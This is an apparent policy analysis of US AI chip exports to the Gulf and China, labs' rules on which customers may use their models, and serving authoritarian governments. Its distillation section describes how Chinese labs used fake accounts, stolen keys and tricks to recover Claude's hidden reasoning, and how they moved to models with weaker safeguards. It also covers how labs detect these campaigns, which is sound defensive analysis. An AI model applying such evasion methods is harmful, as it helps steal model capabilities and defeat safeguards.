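The administration's main argument is that countries that can't buy AI chips from the United States will buy them from another supplier. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", while Biden's had forced Gulf states "into China's arms". A country that starts with American chips trains its engineers on American software and signs long contracts with American cloud companies, so changing suppliers later is expensive. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, adds that the Gulf deals open new markets for American companies and bring Gulf capital into American AI.

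Nvidia makes the same argument about China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that export controls had failed, because they had cost American companies sales and encouraged Chinese competitors to improve.

In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked the government to keep advanced technology from China and to ease sales to countries that commit to "democratic AI" principles. Through OpenAI for Countries, its program for foreign governments, it asks partners to invest in Stargate as well as building data centers at home, which resembles Washington's matching condition. The program's first project was Stargate UAE, although the UAE is not a democracy.

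### The case for holding back

Anthropic starts from a different view of what is scarce. In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the policy paper it published in May, the company argues that China has talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data but too few advanced chips. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. More computing power produces better models, and it also lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods. A lead in chips therefore grows over time.
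2. China can't close the gap on its own soon. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.
3. Chinese labs stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones.
4. If the United States closes those routes, it could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

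If the 4% figure is right, Nvidia could match Huawei's entire output by sending China one twenty-fifth of the computing power it produces. Anthropic also argues that selling to China could help Huawei win the foreign customers the administration wants to keep from it. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, China uses American chips at home, which frees its own chips for data centers in other countries.

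*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses Anthropic of "unfounded confidence" in its opinions. The criticism is partly fair, because the Huawei comparison rests on product plans, which can change, and the 12-to-24-month lead is a forecast about how several policies would work together. The paper has stronger evidence where it reports Chinese executives' own complaints about a lack of chips.

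Anthropic supports exporting some American chips. The same paper backs "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", an aim of the Trump administration, but doesn't discuss data centers in the Gulf. In 2025 Amodei told his staff that Anthropic wanted large data centers banned there. The company may have concluded that it had lost that argument, or it may not want to reopen it with shareholders in Abu Dhabi and Qatar.

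Many members of Congress from both parties agree with Anthropic about China. Roll Call (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026, despite White House opposition. The bill would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS could license advanced chips for China and six other destinations. Its Republican sponsor, Brian Mast, compares chip sales to missile sales, which Congress already reviews. He calls advanced chips "the cutting edge of warfare" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The committee approved more export control bills in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026).

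In a letter quoted by Meeks's office, Democratic Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren also criticized the November 2025 approvals of chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, citing both countries' human rights records and ties to China. Neither the administration nor Anthropic includes the buyers' human rights records in its argument.

### Who profits from which policy

All the companies recommend policies that would help their own business. Nvidia earns money on every chip it is allowed to export. OpenAI is the main tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus, can receive chips there without a license, and may raise part of its next funding round from Gulf funds. It loses little from limits on chip exports to China, since it doesn't offer its products there, and the limits hold back its Chinese competitors.

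Anthropic gains from limits on China in the same way. It also needs enormous amounts of computing power, so it benefits if fewer buyers compete for chips. But its shareholder MGX wants chips for its own data centers and would benefit from easier exports to the Gulf. Biddle's complaint about disclosure therefore applies here too.

The administration gets tariff revenue and large investment announcements in return for access to chips. Members of Congress can't grant that access themselves, but being tough on China is popular with voters in both parties.

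These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims but not to dismiss them, since Nvidia, for example, could be right about dependence and still make a lot of money from it.

### What evidence would settle the argument

Huawei apparently can't yet supply the Gulf at scale, which weakens the administration's case for exporting chips there. The Star reports that by July 2025 Huawei had offered customers in the UAE a few thousand chips of an older model, plus remote use of better systems in China, and had won little business. Sacks saw the offer as a reason to move faster, while other Trump officials saw it as proof that Huawei had little to sell. The second view fits better with the numbers, since Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 chips a year, far more than Huawei had offered. The United States could probably have asked for stricter terms without losing the UAE.

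Supporters of exports could strengthen their case by showing that Gulf buyers of American chips had removed Chinese equipment and invested more in the United States than they had previously planned. Independent audits of who uses the Gulf data centers would also help, but if they revealed large Chinese customers, that would count heavily against the policy.

The argument about dependence looks weak in China's case. Beijing has pursued its own chip industry since 2014, years before the main American controls, and it discouraged companies from buying H200s even when Washington allowed the sale. James reports that domestic chips already dominate the Chinese market. Huang could answer that the controls caused this dominance. To test that, researchers would need to separate the effect of the controls from that of China's subsidies, for example by comparing chips that the United States restricted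 with similar ones that it didn't.

Anthropic's view would gain support if Chinese labs that received many H200s caught up with American labs faster than Chinese labs that didn't. If large deliveries made no visible difference, computing power would look less decisive than Anthropic believes. Tencent's 150,000 approved chips could provide a test once they arrive, but the result would be hard to interpret because the same labs may also rent chips abroad or copy American models through distillation.

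The evidence so far favors treating the UAE and China differently. The UAE has no chip industry to protect and has agreed to cut its AI ties with China, so American sales can plausibly influence what it buys. China's government has told its companies to avoid depending on American chips, and BIS struggles to inspect buyers there.

### The World Liberty stake

Deals negotiated case by case are hard to defend against charges of favoritism, and the charge against the UAE's deal is serious. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE national security adviser behind G42 and MGX, reportedly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Just Security puts the price at half a billion dollars and says the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, cofounded the company.

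When BIS eased the UAE's controls in July 2026, Warren objected that Tahnoun had bought the stake "secretly" and that the Commerce Department was now giving G42 chips without licenses and promising MGX favorable treatment. The department didn't immediately respond to the criticism (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Trump had said in February that he didn't know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. World Liberty has denied that the deal had anything to do with chips.

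Just Security reports that the purchase of the stake came before the November 2025 approvals, and the July rule came after them. The rule's published text sets out the benefits to G42 and MGX. The claim that the stake influenced any of these decisions is an inference, and Just Security writes only that the family's ties "may also have helped".

Other explanations are plausible. The UAE supported the United States in the war with Iran, promised huge investments and had been negotiating for chips since before Trump returned to office. Saudi Arabia's Humain was also approved for 35,000 chips, the same number as G42, on the same day, and it has no reported stake in World Liberty. This makes it less likely that the stake decided the November approvals, though the Trump family's property deals in Saudi Arabia weaken the comparison. The comparison also doesn't apply to the July rule, which favored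 only the UAE. BIS's unexplained promise to MGX is the hardest part to account for.

The president had a conflict of interest even if the stake did not affect his administration's decisions, because his family had a business partner who stood to gain from them. The public learned of the partnership only afterwards. Officials could have reduced the problem by publishing who proposed the terms for G42 and MGX and what objections other agencies raised.

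Congress may still find out, because a future chairman could release the Gulf license records under the Export Control Reform Act, as Mast did with the China records. There will be fewer records after July 2026, since G42 no longer has to apply for licenses. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the change also ended the administration's internal debates over G42's licenses, which had been one of the few checks on them.

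OpenAI, xAI and the other American companies on the approved list have a stake in how the rule came about, because a later administration could reverse it on those grounds even if the companies played no part. A lab counting on chips in Abu Dhabi should keep a record of what it asked the Commerce Department for and know which customers it would move first if the next shipment needed a license again.

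## Deciding which companies may use the models

Most of a lab's customers open an account, pay by card and send requests over a network. They don't need an export license because they never receive a chip. The lab mostly decides whom to accept under its own terms of service, but the US government can override it, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

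### How a lab checks a private customer

In the simplest check, the lab compares the network address of each request, and often the customer's phone number, with its list of supported countries. Payment details are another clue to the customer's location. Anthropic tells customers on its help pages that a card's billing address must be in a supported location and match the card's country.

These checks stop someone in Shanghai who signs up honestly, but they do little against a company willing to lie, which can cheaply rent a foreign network address and buy a virtual payment card. The lab can then ask for identity documents. According to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic does this when it sees signs that someone is reselling its Claude models or using them from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

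A lab has a good reason to ask for documents before it bans anyone. Suppose it has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fake, and its software catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of honest users. The software would flag 23,750 fakes and 99,750 honest users, so about four in five flagged accounts would belong to honest users.

Checking who owns a business customer takes more work. The lab has to look up the company's shareholders and then who owns them, often in countries where company registers are incomplete. That is reasonable for a contract worth millions of dollars but not for a $20 subscription, so for small accounts the lab mostly relies on what customers tell it.

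These decisions are harder to enforce when a lab also sells through cloud companies, as Anthropic does with Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cloud company knows who is paying but may not recognize a distillation campaign, while the lab can recognize one but may not know who the customer is. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that fraudulent networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and third-party cloud platforms. A lab's contract with a cloud company should therefore apply the lab's country and ownership rules to the final customer, and require the cloud company to identify that customer when the lab reports abuse.

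### Location rules and ownership rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish lists of supported countries, and none of them offers its models in mainland China. All three also forbid customers from using the models' answers to build competing models.

These lists don't sort countries by how they are ruled. The UAE was on an early Anthropic list of 95 countries that VentureBeat reproduced, and OpenAI has promised to make ChatGPT available across the country.

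OpenAI began blocking requests to its developer interface from unsupported countries in July 2024. Microsoft, its main partner, sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and said at the time that eligible Chinese businesses could still use them from data centers outside China. A Chinese company that OpenAI had turned away could therefore lawfully buy access from Microsoft. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations to provide a government-issued ID to use some of its most advanced models through the developer interface.

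The labs differ most in how they treat Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A rule based on location allows a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore, because Singapore is a supported country. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused such subsidiaries because of their ownership. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* quotes Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on AI, calling this the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major US AI company, so OpenAI and Google had no public equivalent at the time. OpenAI and Google can still turn away a particular customer, but a Chinese-owned business in Singapore can't tell from a country list whether they will.

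### Anthropic's rule of September 2025

Anthropic's rule bars any organization whose owners control it from a place where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, wherever the organization operates. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

Anthropic said that Chinese companies had been getting around its country list through subsidiaries abroad. It worried that authoritarian governments could put legal pressure on such companies, and that the companies would use Claude to build applications for hostile armies and intelligence services and to improve their own models through distillation. It added that they could then compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. This reason is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those companies.

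An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The company's sales were then running at about $5 billion a year, so losing $200 million a year would have cut them by 4%. Accepting that loss is evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about China, though refusing Gulf investment might have been a much larger sacrifice.

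The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that the rule could affect. Because the rule uses the word "headquartered", it could cover ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which runs its business from Beijing even though foreign investors own more than half of it. A rule based on where a company is registered would have missed ByteDance, because its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands.

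The rule misses several other kinds of company:

- A Chinese company can own 45% of a firm in Singapore and supply its technology, its loans and most of its sales. Anthropic could call that control, but the 50% clause doesn't settle the matter.
- A startup can move. Manus, which Chinese founders started and which built its AI agent partly on Claude, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. If no Chinese company owns most of such a startup, the 50% clause doesn't apply, even though Beijing may still have power over founders with families in China.
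- State companies in supported autocracies such as the UAE can buy access, although their rulers can give them orders too.
- A company can hide its owner. Anthropic reports that the Chinese lab MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to it.

### A Singapore firm with a Chinese owner two levels up

Suppose a company headquartered in China owns 60% of a holding company headquartered in Singapore, which in turn owns 60% of a Singapore firm. Does Anthropic's rule bar the firm?

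Multiplying the two stakes gives 36%, the Chinese company's share of the firm's profits. If "indirect" ownership is measured this way, the firm is well below the 50% line.

Following control up the chain gives a different answer:

1. The Chinese company has a majority of the holding company's votes, so it can normally choose the holding company's directors.
2. Those directors decide how the holding company votes its 60% of the Singapore firm.
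3. The Chinese company can therefore choose the people who run the Singapore firm.

The wording supports the second reading. The main test is control, and the sentence about 50% begins with "This includes", so it describes only one kind of control that the rule covers. The firm is therefore barred even if its ownership is calculated by multiplying the stakes. Multiplying would also make the rule very easy to avoid. In a chain of five companies, each owning 51% of the next, the company at the top would be entitled to only about 6.8% of the profits at the bottom but could still control the whole chain.

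The US Treasury reached the same conclusion for its sanctions. Its 50 percent rule extends sanctions to any entity if sanctioned persons together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. In one of Treasury's published examples, a sanctioned person owns 50% of one company, which owns 50% of another. Sanctions cover both companies, although the person's proportional stake in the second is only 25%.

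Treasury's rule is wider than Anthropic's clause in that it covers a joint venture split exactly in half. But it is based only on ownership, so it doesn't automatically cover a company that a sanctioned person controls with a 40% stake. Anthropic's wording would cover similar control from China.

The affiliates rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published in September works much like Treasury's. It applied Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities, alone or together. It also counted stakes held by companies restricted because of their owners, so the restrictions passed down a chain of ownership. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that the rule went further than Treasury's by subjecting a company with several restricted owners to the strictest of those owners' license requirements. Exporters who knew that a company had a listed owner but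 couldn't determine that owner's share also had to get a license.

None of this is in force now. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 after an agreement with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, reports that the notice came only days before the suspension was due to end. The rule could take effect again within weeks, or BIS could extend the suspension again.

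| Test | What triggers it | Does it cover the Singapore firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule | Control from an unsupported region, including ownership above 50% | Yes |
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | Sanctioned owners with 50% or more in total | Only if the Chinese owner is under sanctions |
| BIS's affiliates rule | Listed owners with 50% or more in total | Not while the suspension lasts; after that, only if the Chinese owner is listed |
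| BIS's November 2026 rule on data centers | Headquarters or ultimate parent in China | Probably, if it rents enough chips |

Treasury and BIS base their rules on named wrongdoers, while Anthropic's rule depends on the country a company's owners are from. A lab that copied Treasury's rule would still accept thousands of Chinese-owned companies that no agency has listed. A lab with a country rule refuses all of them, so it has more need to explain how it treats doubtful cases. Anthropic could do this by publishing a few worked examples, as Treasury has.

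### The distillation campaigns

Distillation is ordinary in itself, and labs regularly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it secretly, on a huge scale and through fake accounts. By its description, such a campaign works roughly like this:

1. A reseller, known in China as a "transfer station", opens thousands of accounts using false identities, stolen cards or other customers' stolen access keys.
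2. The Chinese lab sends Claude large numbers of coding, reasoning and other tasks through these accounts, often with instructions to write out its reasoning.
3. The lab saves the exchanges and removes the bad ones.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar reasoning and answers.

Claude's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic hides the full version and returns a coded reference to it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

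In February 2026, Anthropic accused three labs of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report accuses seven:

| Lab | Period | Exchanges | Accounts that Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 2026 | 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Before February 2026 | 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Before February 2026 | 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
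| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | Not given |

The report gives no totals for MiniMax's reseller or for SenseTime, which it accuses of buying saved exchanges from data vendors. The other five labs account for about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. The periods differ and Anthropic has become better at finding these accounts, so the campaigns may have grown less than that.

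Anthropic had already described part of Alibaba's campaign in a June letter to US senators. The letter cited 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two figures can't be added.

The June figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Moonshot's ten-day operation relayed almost 300,000 requests, an average of fewer than six per account per day. A lab that looked at these accounts one by one would see little wrong with most of them.

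Price is not a major obstacle either. Labs bill by the token, a small piece of text. If Alibaba's 151 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 302 billion tokens. Even at the $50 per million tokens that Fortune (2026) gives for Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, that would cost about $15 million. The text sent with each request could multiply the bill several times, but Moonshot alone raised $2 billion in May.

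Some of the traffic came from users who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with China's army, sent video surveillance records of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police department also reached Claude this way. Anthropic had imposed its ownership rule partly to prevent military and security use, but these users got access without trying to evade it.

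### How good the evidence is

Anthropic competes with all these labs and wants tighter export controls, so it benefits if the public believes its claims. It based its attributions on network addresses, account data and similar clues. In Moonshot's case, it matched account data to the public profiles of senior staff. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions or find out how many exchanges were used in training.

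The US government supports the main claim. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of copying from Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying.

Their advisory is careless in places. It describes a DeepSeek campaign between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not been released by then, among the models copied. DeepSeek may have copied them later, but an accusation this serious should have its dates right.

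TechInformed found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded publicly when Anthropic first accused them in February. Alibaba declined to comment in June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

In July, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Fable to build its Kimi K3 model and of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the United States had no evidence and was applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models come out very soon after the American ones they supposedly copy. In September, it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if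 Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

The ministry is right that American companies learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to download, whereas Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using thousands of fake accounts, which the ministry's July statement doesn't mention.

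The short interval is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because a lab that is already set up to copy can use a new model almost at once. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The short interval is still a reason to doubt that copying explains everything, since Chinese labs also need skilled researchers and a strong model of their own to train.

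Inside China, the claim that these companies leaked customers' data to Claude may hurt them more than the charge of copying. The business publication Caixin put the alleged leak in the headline of its report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). A Chinese state company that chose Kimi to keep its data in China would have good reason to be angry.

### Finding disguised accounts

A lab has to look for similarities between accounts, since each one can look normal by itself. Anthropic found DeepSeek accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also looks for the same kind of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. The security agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions that process as much text as a whole company.

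Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so finding a reseller can reveal several labs that use it. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind the accounts before it acts.

A lab can also make the answers less useful to copy. Claude now summarizes its reasoning, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic stopped new developer accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a method attackers had used to expose the hidden text. The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This is riskier because the suspicion may be wrong. An honest customer could appeal an open refusal, but might never know they had received deliberately worse code.

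Labs need to share information because stronger safeguards at one lab can move part of the problem to a competitor, as Zhipu's behavior shows. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards, then switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's top model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker.

Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Limiting access to known customers is the most reliable protection, but it also excludes small companies and researchers who have done nothing wrong. A lab that restricted every model this way would lose much of its business.

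The law offers limited help. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that export controls as of June 2026 didn't cover unauthorized distillation at scale. The title of Uren (2026), *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, is probably right if beating distillation means stopping it. But labs can still make it slower, more expensive and less complete, which may matter a good deal to a company whose best model leads by only a few months.

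### What the bans cost

A country ban punishes people for a government they didn't choose. A student in Chengdu has no more say over the Communist Party than a student in Abu Dhabi has over the ruling family, but only the student in Abu Dhabi can use Claude. The loss is greatest for people whose government restricts what they can read. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its models to avoid those subjects.

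Anthropic couldn't fix this just by adding China to its list. Chinese rules require approval for AI services offered to the public, and regulators would expect Claude to avoid the same subjects. The ban mainly hurts people who would use Claude through a foreign connection despite those rules. A lab might want to tolerate small personal accounts for their sake, but Moonshot's operation made fewer than six requests per account per day, so it would have looked exactly like a large number of these users.

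Another objection is that bans push companies toward Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. US AI companies' absence from China has helped local developers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. One user's software may download the same model many times, so download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model.

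The ban can't explain most of this popularity, because many of the companies that choose Chinese models are free to buy American ones. DoorDash uses Kimi for simpler work, and the coding company Cursor used it to help build its own agent. Price is a better explanation:

| Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Fable (Anthropic) | $50 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | $4.40 |
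| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 |

A Chinese-owned company in Singapore is in a different position from DoorDash. If every American lab refused it, it would have to use a Chinese or open model, and its spending would probably help fund the labs that Anthropic wants to hold back. Anthropic would also lose any chance to see misuse. Despite these drawbacks, refusal is justified for a company that would otherwise copy Claude or supply the Chinese army, but it is harder to justify for a shipping firm that wants help with invoices.

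The Trump administration has tried to distinguish copying AI models from releasing them openly. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open-weight models in the same week it accused Moonshot of theft. Labs could make a similar distinction by assigning most of their investigators to companies that develop AI and fewer to those that only use it.

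The most convincing criticism of Anthropic's rule is that majority ownership is a poor sign of state control. Read literally, the rule bars Volvo Cars, which is based in Gothenburg and listed in Stockholm, because Geely, a private Chinese carmaker, owns more than three-quarters of it. A state can also gain influence through a much smaller stake. In 2021, a Chinese state-backed investor bought only 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a board seat.

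Anthropic can answer that Beijing could pressure Geely's owner, who could then pressure Volvo, and that no lab can study the politics of every customer. An ownership percentage is also easy to check and hard to dispute. These are good reasons to presume that a Chinese-owned company is a risk, but they do little to justify refusing to consider evidence that it isn't.

A better rule would keep the 50% ownership threshold and let companies apply for an exemption. Volvo, for example, could show that its own staff in Sweden control its accounts and data, and agree to let Anthropic audit its use and cut off its access if requests start coming from its parent company. It would have to name everyone with access, and its contract would cap its usage. A company that develops its own frontier models wouldn't qualify. Reviewing applications would take some staff time, and Anthropic could recover that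 cost from the customers it now turns away.

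## Deciding whether to serve an authoritarian government

When the customer is a ministry, a lab already knows who controls it without tracing a parent company. The lab still has to decide which agencies it will serve and for which tasks, and how it would notice if one of them broke the terms.

### What OpenAI offers governments

OpenAI for Countries, the program behind Stargate UAE, began in May 2025. OpenAI offered to help governments build data centers, adapt ChatGPT for their citizens and set up startup funds with money from both sides. It wanted ten projects in the first phase. In 2026, OpenAI expanded the program to cover schooling, health, cybersecurity and disaster response.

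In its launch statement, OpenAI (2025) promised to spread "democratic AI" and gave three examples: people's freedom to choose how they use and direct AI, free markets, and preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". None of these requires a government to hold elections, so a monarchy could qualify by promising restraint, even if nobody in the country could hold it to that promise.

The agreements differ widely in substance. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chile's agreement is non-binding and specifies no investment. Kazakhstan's school program grew out of a memorandum signed during the Kazakh president's visit to the United States in November 2025 (The Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Joins First Global Cohort of OpenAI Edu Initiative*). The school figures below come from a progress report OpenAI (2026) published in May.

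| Government | What the agreement covers | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Data center, ChatGPT nationwide, government services, schools | One government pilot, on food imports |
| Kazakhstan | ChatGPT for schools in all 20 regions | 84,000 educators trained |
| Jordan | An AI assistant for schools, Siraj | Over 1 million students and 100,000 teachers have used it |
| Singapore | Tools and training for teachers | Joined the school program in May 2026 |
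| Estonia | A localized ChatGPT for schools | Over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers |
| Chile | Training for civil servants, help for startups | Signed in November 2026 |

The UAE, Kazakhstan and Jordan are authoritarian states, as is Singapore by V-Dem's measure. OpenAI serves them mostly through schools so far.

The UAE has the broadest agreement. OpenAI promised nationwide ChatGPT in 2025, but this added less than it seemed to because people there could already use it. The agreements of November 2026 are more concrete. Abu Dhabi is converting some of its regulations into a form AI systems can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check permit and certificate applications. Stanciuc reports that officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. G42's subsidiary Inception42 also signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to the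 country's government, businesses and schools. Abu Dhabi wants to become the first "AI-native" government, but Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) points out that only a food import pilot exists today.

Other companies have similar customers. Microsoft agreed in March 2025 to build a government cloud for Abu Dhabi with G42's Core42. xAI's Saudi partner, Humain, plans to build Grok into government software. In December 2025, xAI announced that it would also bring Grok to more than a million schoolchildren in El Salvador, where President Nayib Bukele has removed most limits on his power. Anthropic signed a memorandum on health, education and other public services in February 2026 with Rwanda, whose president, Paul Kagame, won his last election with 99% of the vote. Anthropic's ownership rule would bar a Chinese-owned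 firm in Singapore even if it only wanted help with invoices, but the rule doesn't stop Anthropic from working with Kagame's government.

### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). The chatbot would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might come with content restrictions. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. People in the UAE would still get the global ChatGPT, which would tell them when local law blocked an answer.

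On the day that story appeared, OpenAI published its rules for such versions in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Localization may change language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the user must be told in the answer what kind of information is missing and why. A version that praised the ruling family without disclosing the slant would break both rules.

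OpenAI makes these two promises for products it offers directly to consumers, but the Emirati version is for the government. If a ministry used it to answer questions on its own website, an Emirati asking about a jailed activist might get a slanted answer with no notice, and OpenAI could say that the ministry was providing the service. OpenAI should say whether the promises cover that case.

If outsiders had access to both the global and Emirati versions, they could test this cheaply by asking each the same 1,000 political questions in Arabic and English. People would then compare the answers without knowing which version produced them. Some differences, such as local examples, would be harmless, but a pattern of missing criticism would not be. OpenAI could publish the results without revealing anything about how it trains models.

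### Sorting uses by risk

The risk depends on what an agency can do to a person with the model's answer, and on whether anyone can undo it. The uses below are listed roughly from least to most dangerous.

| Use | Example | Main danger | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services and schooling | A Kazakh teacher plans a lesson | Slanted material; a record of what students ask | Encourages it |
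| Administration | An Abu Dhabi official checks a food import application | The state applies the same checks to its critics | Encourages it |
| Censorship | A regulator looks for posts to delete | People lose access to facts without knowing it | Lets ChatGPT leave out illegal content if it tells the user |
| Policing and surveillance | Police search a suspect's messages, or everyone's | Arrest for opinions | Allows some policing but not mass domestic surveillance |
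| Military and intelligence | Analysts translate intercepted calls or choose targets | Deaths; persecution of exiles | Allows it for some partners if people control the use of force |

A system can move down this table without any change to its software, since one that checks a food import application against the rules can also check a journalist's residence permit. Abu Dhabi's safeguards would help little in that case. Human review protects people from the model's mistakes, but not from a repressive law. If a rule forbids unapproved political groups, tracing a refusal to the right paragraph helps an official enforce the ban more accurately.

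School programs carry some of this risk too. A student may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't ask a teacher, so the records could be valuable to a security service. The UAE's data law generally requires consent before anyone processes personal data, but it has an exception for protecting a public interest (The National, 2025). In a country where the rulers decide what the public interest is, a lab would do better not to keep the records.

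### What the labs forbid

OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* sets its rules for police, military and intelligence customers. It rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgment, uses that evade the law or oversight, and helping with gross violations of human rights. It doesn't rule out intelligence work, investigations or offensive military operations.

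The principles favor democracies. OpenAI made the same case in a May letter to Amnesty International, writing that AI can help "democratic societies protect people" (OpenAI, 2026). But the principles leave room for other governments. They state that some American partners don't fit "a democracy-based framework", and that strategic alignment may count in their favor but isn't decisive. This combines the regime, alignment and conduct tests, but OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight it gives each one.

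Some of the wording would also give much weaker protection in Abu Dhabi than in Ohio:

- The surveillance ban covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring. A ruler who makes the law can authorize almost anything.
- It forbids retaliation against people for the "lawful exercise of rights". That doesn't clearly protect someone whose government has made criticism a crime.
- It covers people within a government's own jurisdiction, so a dissident who has fled to London falls outside it.

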